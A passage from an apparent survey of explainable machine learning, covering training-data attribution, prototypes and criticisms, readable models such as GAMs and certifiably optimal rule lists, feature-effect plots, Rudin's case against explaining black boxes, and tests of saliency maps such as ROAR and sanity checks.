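Two methods from 2018 avoid the Hessian. Yeh and colleagues' representer points use the fact that, if a network's last layer has finished training with weight decay, its weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' features. A class score, before its conversion to a probability, is then a sum with one term per training example:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

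Here fᵢ and f are the features that the last layer receives for training example i and for the new input, and αᵢ is larger when the model fits example i badly. A positive term supports the class and a negative one counts against it. The sum is exact, but it treats the features as fixed, so it leaves out how each example affected the earlier layers during training. Basu and colleagues point out that the method also cannot estimate what would happen if an example were removed, as influence functions can.

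Deep k-nearest neighbours, by Papernot and McDaniel, finds the training examples whose activations are closest to the new input's at every layer. If the neighbours mostly share one label throughout the network, the prediction has strong support. If their labels differ more than they do for ordinary held-out cases, the method gives the prediction low credibility, which can expose adversarial inputs. The neighbours show which examples have similar representations in the network, but these are not necessarily the examples that shaped the prediction. For example, training images of dogs have helped a network classify an image of a fish.

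### Training-data attribution for language models

Tracing a language model's output to its training text could help developers debug the model, or help decide which writers deserve payment. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as its target and replaced the Hessian with a damped approximation that is easier to invert. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues still called finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). Their method briefly trains the model towards and away from its own output, then measures which training texts' losses change.

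Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions could find the training sentences responsible for a model's correct answers. To know which sentences were responsible, they trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical pattern or a fact, and kept the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right.

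The results depended heavily on the pattern. For "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the same construction, but for "The boy hurt himself" the best method reached only 30%. A keyword search scored 100% on the second pattern but did worse than the best influence method on most others. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35%.

Some of the apparent misses were reasonable, since a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". With one method, 66% of the top sentences for facts in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may also learn a fact from many sentences rather than a few. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that its training data supported.

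Results for larger models are similar. Ruis and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. A model may not have learned a fact from a document that states it, so retraining is a fairer test. Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that removing influential sentences that gave only indirect evidence for a grammatical rule reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But such checks need a lot of computation; those in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

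No method has become the standard. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that covers choosing training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts, found no method that was best at every task, and simple alternatives were sometimes good enough. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effect of removing or reweighting data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that because methods disagree, someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports their claim about a text's influence.

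### MMD-critic: typical and atypical examples

Examples can also summarise a whole dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argued that typical cases, called prototypes, encourage people to overgeneralise. Their method, MMD-critic, adds criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly. Some networks use built-in prototypes to make predictions, but MMD-critic only selects examples for a person to look at.

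It needs a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is high for similar cases and near zero for very different ones. It chooses prototypes that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average k between data points) − 2 · (average k between data points and prototypes) + (average k between prototypes)

The choice of prototypes doesn't affect the first term. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Criticisms are the points where the witness function is furthest from zero:

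w(x) = (average k between x and the data) − (average k between x and the prototypes)

An extra term keeps the criticisms varied. MMD-critic adds prototypes and criticisms one at a time, and this greedy search has the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME under certain conditions on the kernel.

Suppose a dataset has four photographs of dogs on grass, four of dogs indoors and two of dogs in costumes, and the kernel k is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. With two prototypes, MMD² is 0.06 if one is on grass and one indoors, 0.26 if one is on grass and one in costume, and 0.56 if both are on grass. With the first pair, the witness function is −0.1 for the grass and indoor photographs and 0.2 for the costume photographs, so a costume photograph becomes the first criticism.

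Bodria and colleagues show a similar result for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The criticisms include planes on white backgrounds, which suggests that most planes in the collection appear against the sky. This could alert a developer to a possible shortcut, but it describes only the data and doesn't show whether a classifier trained on them uses the sky.

In a pilot study, four men sorted animal photographs into groups such as red foxes and kit foxes, after seeing different selections of examples.

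| Examples shown | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random examples, same number | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The study had four participants, whose scores varied widely, so it can't establish that adding criticisms improves on prototypes alone. The criticisms also made participants slower. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. Another objected that Kim and colleagues had not compared their criticisms with outliers found by existing methods.

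## Readable models and summaries of a whole model

SHAP values, heat maps and influence functions are computed separately from the prediction they explain, so they can be inaccurate. A readable model removes this risk because its own curves, rules or point scores produce the prediction. An organisation that keeps a black-box model can summarise its behaviour across all inputs with plots or a global surrogate.

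### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and g converts the outcome to a scale on which effects add up. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A 10% risk of death has log-odds of about −2.2. If a high fever adds 1, the log-odds rise to −1.2 and the risk rises to 23%. A linear model is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

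Separate curves for each feature can't express interactions between features, so a GA²M (a GAM with pairwise terms) adds functions fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can view as heat maps. The training algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error each explains, and keeps the best few.

One pairwise term can represent "1 OR 1" exactly. But if the output is 1 when an odd number of three on/off features are on, knowing any two of them doesn't help predict it, so curves for single features and heat maps for pairs are useless. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) warns that GAMs lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many features.

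### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor.

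A rule-learning program in the same project learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked very well. But a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home. The researchers knew how to correct the neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the network had learned.

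In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a GA²M on that project's data, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but now an expert could see this in a graph and delete or redraw the term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the dataset recorded every rate between 40 and 120 as zero.

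The table gives the AUC for this task and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA²M matched or beat the black-box models in the table, but the differences were small and the table included no neural network. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, so it was probably at least as accurate as the GA²M.

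An expert who repairs the asthma curve also has to guess its correct shape, because the data don't show how asthma patients would do without intensive care. The repaired model would probably score worse than the original in a test on the same data, since the test patients with asthma received that care too.

Readability also depends on size. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a doctor could look through, but the readmission model had 4,456. For that model, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that most raised each patient's risk. These lists resemble attributions, except that they show the numbers the model added up.

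*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the software package of that name, introduced the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a fast implementation of the GA²M. The EBM cycles through the features, fitting a small tree to one feature at a time and adding only a small fraction of the tree's correction to the model. After many cycles, the trees for each feature add up to that feature's curve. The steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Nori and colleagues compared AUCs on five datasets using each program's default settings.

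| Dataset | EBM | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom customers leaving | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Income | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit fraud | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

Tuning might have changed the order, and the heart-disease dataset has only 303 patients.

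A curve can also contain jumps that are only noise. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that the second might be an artefact. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) develops confidence intervals for EBM curves, which could help users tell real jumps from noise.

### Rule lists and decision sets

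A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues published Bayesian rule lists in 2015 and used them to predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Their method collects conditions that occur often in the data, then searches at random for lists that fit well, favoring those with few, short rules. The first rule in their list assigned a 58.9% risk of stroke within a year to patients over 60 with paralysis on one side. The list's AUC was 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂, a score doctors already used, and 0.774 for a random forest.

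Later rules in a rule list are harder to interpret, because the sixth rule, for example, applies only to people who don't fit the first five. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec therefore proposed interpretable decision sets in 2016, in which each rule applies independently of the others. Training rewards accuracy and penalises long rules, large sets and rules that overlap. In their user study, people answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about rule lists. Rules can still overlap after training, so the model needs a way to choose between those that conflict.

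### CORELS and COMPAS

A random search can't show whether a better list exists. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) can, as Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It finds the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than half a percentage point.

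From 122 conditions, CORELS could build about 1.8 million three-rule lists and 211 million four-rule lists. It uses a branch-and-bound search to avoid checking most of them. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.2% of all cases. Adding rules can't undo those errors, so every list that begins with these two rules scores at least 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, and CORELS can discard them all.

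Other bounds shrink the search further. For example, a rule that covers less than 0.5% of the cases can't reduce errors enough to offset its penalty. When CORELS has examined or eliminated every list, it has proved that the remaining one is the best. On the datasets tested, it generally found that list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to performance on the training data and to lists built from the chosen conditions.

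Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to records of 6,907 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. In ten rounds of training and testing, this list was typical of seven:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
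3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In the other three rounds, the lists had an extra rule for ages 23 to 25. CORELS had an average test accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, the secret commercial score that ProPublica had investigated. Random forests, support vector machines and six other methods did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

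CORELS had an advantage because it trained on people from the same county and years as the test cases. None of the methods was very accurate. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so always predicting no new charge would have been right 54% of the time. Still, the result is strong evidence that COMPAS's 130 or more inputs added little for this task.

The short lists also repeated the pattern that ProPublica had criticised. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for black people than for white people. CORELS didn't use race, but black people in the data were younger and had more prior offences on average. A readable model can be unfair, but people can see which of its rules to dispute.

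### Integer scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with a few whole-number weights, which people can add up without a calculator. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, and doctors use hundreds of them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point each for having two or more prior arrests, a longer arrest record, any arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2.

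| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression to whole numbers often gives a poor scoring system. If three features each have a weight of 0.4, rounding removes all of them, although together they add 1.2 to the score. The RiskSLIM algorithm searches directly for the whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that best fit the data, with a penalty for each feature used. The search is computationally hard, but RiskSLIM can solve problems with a moderate number of features within minutes.

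### Networks that explain themselves

Rules and points work poorly for photographs, because a single pixel means little. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues developed in 2018 and 2019, classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. For bird species, it works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers describing each cell.
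2. The network compares every cell with 2,000 learned prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. A prototype might represent the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest cell, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance and ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is large when d is near zero and close to zero when d is large.
4. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities.

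During training, the method periodically replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training picture of the same species, so users can look at the actual picture behind each prototype. The explanation consists of these patches and the similarities and weights that determine the score.

On cropped photographs of birds, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network when VGG-19 supplied its convolutional layers (78.0% compared with 75.1%), but less accurate when ResNet-152 did (78.0% compared with 81.5%). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%, but a user would then have three sets of prototypes to inspect.

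ProtoPNet's weak point is its similarity measure. The model's last step is readable, but the convolutional layers before it are still a black box, so an explanation can show that two patches were scored as similar but not whether the score reflects their colour, shape or texture. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that image compression barely visible to people could change the similarities substantially.

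Self-explaining neural networks, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in 2018, have a similar division. They compute

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for this input. Without further constraints, this form guarantees nothing. A network could set a single concept to 1 for every input and put the whole black box into its weight.

Training penalises the network if the weights don't describe how the output responds to small changes. Suppose the output f(x) = x² is the product of a concept h(x) = x and its weight θ(x) = x. At x = 3, the weight is 3 but the output rises at a rate of 6, so training penalises the network. The penalty makes the explanation behave more like a linear model near each input. But the network learns the concepts itself, and people still have to work out what they mean.

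Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, use concepts that people have named and labelled. One part of the network predicts the concepts, and another predicts the answer from them, so a doctor, for example, can correct a predicted concept and see how the diagnosis changes. Nguyen and colleagues list labelling costs and a possible loss of accuracy as drawbacks, and cite evidence that these networks can also take shortcuts that bypass the intended concepts.

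### Plots of a feature's effect

An additive model's curves show each feature's effect directly. For a black box, the traditional substitute is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001. The plot is made by setting one feature to the same value in every row of the data, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other values.

A partial dependence plot can hide opposite effects because it averages predictions across people. If a higher dose raises predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, the plot is flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, from Goldstein and colleagues, show a separate line for each patient, which makes the two groups visible.

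Both plots can use impossible combinations of feature values when features are correlated. Suppose four people are aged 20, 30, 40 and 50 and have 0, 10, 20 and 30 years of work experience. A model predicts a salary of 20 thousand plus one thousand for each year of experience. But it predicts a meaningless 200 thousand for anyone who would have had to start work before age 15, because its training data included no such cases.

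To find the partial dependence at age 20, the method gives all four people that age. This gives three of them impossible careers, and the average prediction is (20 + 200 + 200 + 200)/4 = 155 thousand. At age 50, all four careers are possible and the average is 35 thousand. The plot seems to show that salary falls steeply with age, although age doesn't affect the model's prediction for any realistic person.

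Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in 2016 to avoid this. ALE divides a feature's range into narrow bins. For each person in a bin, it changes the feature only to the bin's two edges and records the difference between the two predictions. It averages the differences within each bin, then adds up the averages from left to right to draw a curve. With two-year bins, nobody in the example gets an impossible career, every difference is zero, and the curve is correctly flat.

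ALE also requires less computation. For 1,000 people, it needs 2,000 predictions, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50,000. But different parts of the ALE curve come from different people, so the curve doesn't show how one person's prediction would change if their age went from 20 to 50. Like partial dependence, ALE averages effects across people, so opposite effects cancel out.

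### Importance across many good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici pointed out in 2018 that a feature can be important in one accurate model and irrelevant in another. They measured a model's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature's values across the data points and dividing the model's error after shuffling by its error before. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best.

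Suppose income and education are so closely related that a model can use either and be wrong 10% of the time. Shuffling the income values raises the income model's error to 30%, a ratio of 3, but doesn't affect the education model, whose ratio is 1. The range for income is therefore at least 1 to 3, so good predictions are possible without it. Fisher and colleagues used such ranges to study how far recidivism models depend on race and sex. They suggested that the ranges could also help people reason about secret models such as COMPAS, but this works only if the secret model resembles those in the chosen class.

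### Trees distilled from a black box

A global surrogate, such as one of TREPAN's trees, summarises a model with a second, readable model instead of plots. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton trained a "soft" decision tree to imitate a network that recognised handwritten digits. Each branch uses a weighted sum of all the pixels to calculate the probability of going right, so the tree is harder to read than a short list of rules. Its accuracy was 96.76% when it learned from the network's probabilities and at most 94.45% when it learned from the correct labels alone. The network's accuracy was 99.21%, so the network and the better tree must have disagreed on at least 2.4% of the test digits.

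Also in 2017, Bastani, Kim and Bastani built ordinary decision trees. Like TREPAN, their method uses the black box to label new cases, which it generates from an estimate of the input distribution. When the black box was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, their trees imitated it substantially better than several alternatives did.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate uses the same features as the black box. Rudin gives the example of a recidivism model that uses age and criminal record but not race. Because these features are correlated with race, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with the rule "predict arrest if the person is black". The rule would describe a real pattern in the predictions but misrepresent how the model made them. Rudin therefore recommends calling surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

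### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued that decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations. A post-hoc explanation can't match the black box in every case, because a readable explanation that did could replace the black box. A defendant therefore can't tell whether the explanation holds for their own case.

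An explanation may also leave out too much. In Rudin's heat maps for a photograph of a husky, the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

Other problems arise when people use the model. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge as an input, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it properly. Models with many inputs also create more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

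The first two objections apply more to approximate explanations and heat maps than to counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check. Rudin replies that the smallest change isn't necessarily the easiest one for a particular person. The practical objections also apply partly to readable models, since a company can keep a simple model secret. Rudin believes COMPAS might be readable if its owner published it.

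Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

A ban is much easier to justify if readable models are as accurate as black boxes. Rudin called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while studying the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as black boxes, although the organisers had asked for a black box with an explanation.

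Rudin also gave a theoretical reason to expect simple, accurate models. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, and if it is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is plausible but not guaranteed. The example with three on/off features has no accurate additive model with pairwise terms. Semenova and colleagues argued in 2023 that noisy data make simple, accurate models more likely. That fits recidivism prediction, where every method was wrong about a third of the time, but it gives less reason to expect such models for tasks with little noise.

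Recent benchmarks show that the EBM predicts less well on average than some less readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. With each model tuned and several versions of it combined, the EBM scored 1,292, LightGBM (a boosted-tree program) 1,532 and RealMLP (a neural network) 1,569. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM in about 80% of comparisons. The EBM was still well ahead of a random forest with default settings, whose score was fixed at 1,000.

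The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models. These transformers, pretrained on many tables, read a new dataset and make predictions without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its model, in a single pass, beats every other on TabArena, including tuned combinations of models. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the processing in such models as opaque but finds signs of structured computation.

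Elo ratings count wins, so a loss by 0.001 matters as much as a loss by 0.1. Readable models could therefore lose often but by small margins, and for some tasks the difference may be negligible. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites earlier tests in which the EBM performed about as well as XGBoost on credit data. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that a transformer designed to show each feature's separate effect predicted about as well as its black-box counterpart. Other researchers are trying to make foundation models readable. For example, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which produces a GAM's curves in one pass.

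TabArena compares models on fixed tables, so it also doesn't test Rudin's claim that readable models help people improve their data. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. In the pneumonia study, readability did help in this way, because the strange heart-rate curve led researchers to a quirk in how the data had been recorded.

The evidence therefore supports Rudin's proposal, because a particular hospital or court can find out how much accuracy a readable model would lose only by building a good one and comparing it with the black box. It doesn't support the stronger claim that readable models are generally as accurate as black boxes.

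## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model and useful to people

Researchers test explanations in two ways. They check explanations against the model's behaviour, and they observe whether people who see explanations do a task better. In 2017, most papers did neither carefully. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the usual standard amounted to "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation:

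- Application-grounded evaluation puts explanations in front of the people who would use them, doing their real work. A bank could give loan officers the black box's decisions with and without explanations and count the mistakes they catch. Explanations written by a colleague provide a useful comparison.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The study of anchors, in which students predicted a model's answers, was of this kind.
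- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of rules in a list.

Tests on real tasks give the strongest evidence but require the most resources. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxy measures appropriate mainly after experiments with people had validated them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) noted that few such experiments existed. Most tests from this period checked explanations only against the model.

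### Deleting the highest-ranked regions

If a saliency map ranks the parts of a picture correctly, destroying the top-ranked parts should quickly lower the class score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, replaced regions with random pixel values in the order the map gave and measured

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)], for k from 0 to L

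where f is the class score, x⁰ is the original picture, xᵏ is the picture after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and the final figure is an average over many pictures.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 10. Perturbing regions in the order one heatmap ranks them lowers the score to 6, 5 and 5, so the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop from the original score, is (0 + 4 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.5. With another heatmap's order, the score falls to 9, 8 and 5, and the AOPC is 2. Both orders lead to the same final score, but the first heatmap ranks the important regions higher.

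Samek and colleagues used 5,040 pictures from each of three collections and replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional method and then the plain gradient. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Some of the researchers had helped invent LRP, but they argued that nothing in the test favoured it. They also reported that LRP's maps compressed into smaller files and took this as a sign of less noise, but file size is a weak measure because a blank map would compress best.

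Deletion, like all masking methods, produces images unlike the training data, so the model's score may fall for that reason alone.

### Retraining after deletion

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) tries to separate two reasons why accuracy falls when pixels are deleted: the pixels held useful information, or the network was never trained on pictures damaged in this way. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) computed an importance map for every training and test picture, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures. If the new network, which has learned to ignore the flat colour, still classifies well, the deleted pixels held little indispensable information.

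A control experiment showed how much retraining matters. Deleting 90% of the pixels at random cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%, but retraining on the altered images brought it back up to 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the model had been trained on.

Hooker and colleagues also made artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

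The full experiment covered three photograph collections and 18 ways of ranking pixels. It produced 540 modified datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them, and the researchers trained five networks on each. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using any network. SmoothGrad did not help, but two related methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

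These results are damaging if the aim is to find the pixels that carry the most information about the label. They are less conclusive about faithfulness, because ROAR scores a map of one network by the accuracy of another. For the classifier that recognised horses by a tag in the corner, a map that highlights the tag is correct. But a network retrained without tags can learn what horses look like, so accuracy would hardly fall and the correct map would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, which is another case of the "1 OR 1" problem. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed.

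The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. The new network can identify a bird from a bird-shaped hole, much as a selector network can encode a label in its choice of words. In 2022, Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD, a variant that fills the hole with blended neighbouring pixels to disguise its outline.

### A bias towards blurred maps

Integrated Gradients again did poorly in a comparison on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), deleting the 70% of pixels that the method ranked highest did not reduce accuracy after retraining. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best, but the researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its score rose to match those of the top two.

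Song, Cha and Seo (2023) confirmed the suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They first compared deleting scattered random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network. The table gives accuracy after retraining on photographs of 200 bird species.

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
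| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can guess a missing pixel from those around it but can't reconstruct a missing block. The rectangle therefore explains nothing about the model but scores far better on ROAR.

The 2026 version of the paper then blurred real maps without using the model. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A two-pixel example shows why this is possible. If the label always equals the first pixel, a map that marks the first pixel for every model gets a perfect ROAR score, even for a model that uses only the second.

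This bias may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A fair comparison would have to blur every method's maps to the same degree.

### Randomising the network

A different kind of test checks whether a map depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two versions.

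The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Each step destroys more of what the network has learned, so its saliency maps should change. If they don't, they can't help anyone debug the network.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. The network memorised the false labels well enough to reach over 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but it does no better than chance on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be explaining the relation between pictures and labels.

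"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested whether saliency maps change when a model's weights are randomized and when the model is trained on random labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two failing methods looked almost unchanged when the weights in the higher layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

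Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. After randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture, but the signs of the attributions no longer bore any relation to the original ones. The multiplication by the input accounts for this. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1):

| Network | Gradient | Gradient × input | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, −1, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 3) |
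| Random | (−1, 2, −2, −1) | (0, 0, −2, −1) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |

The signed maps contradict each other, but a heat map of absolute values highlights the last two pixels in both cases because only those pixels aren't black. Without signs, the maps these methods produce therefore partly show the photograph itself.

Passing the tests proves little, because random numbers computed from the network's weights would also pass. The plain gradient passed them but did worse than a random ranking in ROAR.

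### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation behaves this way. The analysis starts with a network of random filters and considers one small patch of the image.

A filter fires on an image patch only if their dot product is positive, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive signals, so it adds up the filters that fired, all with positive weights. The differences among many random filters average out, leaving the patch they have in common. Doing this for every patch reproduces the image, whichever class the user asks about. The ordinary gradient also includes negative signals, so the contributions cancel and leave noise.

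After training, the filters ignore some patches of the picture, such as those without edges, so the guided backpropagation map reproduces only part of the picture and looks like a clean drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues tested whether the map depends on the class by computing maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 photographs with a trained VGG-16. The two maps differed far less with guided backpropagation than with the gradient. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

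### Does the result depend on the task?

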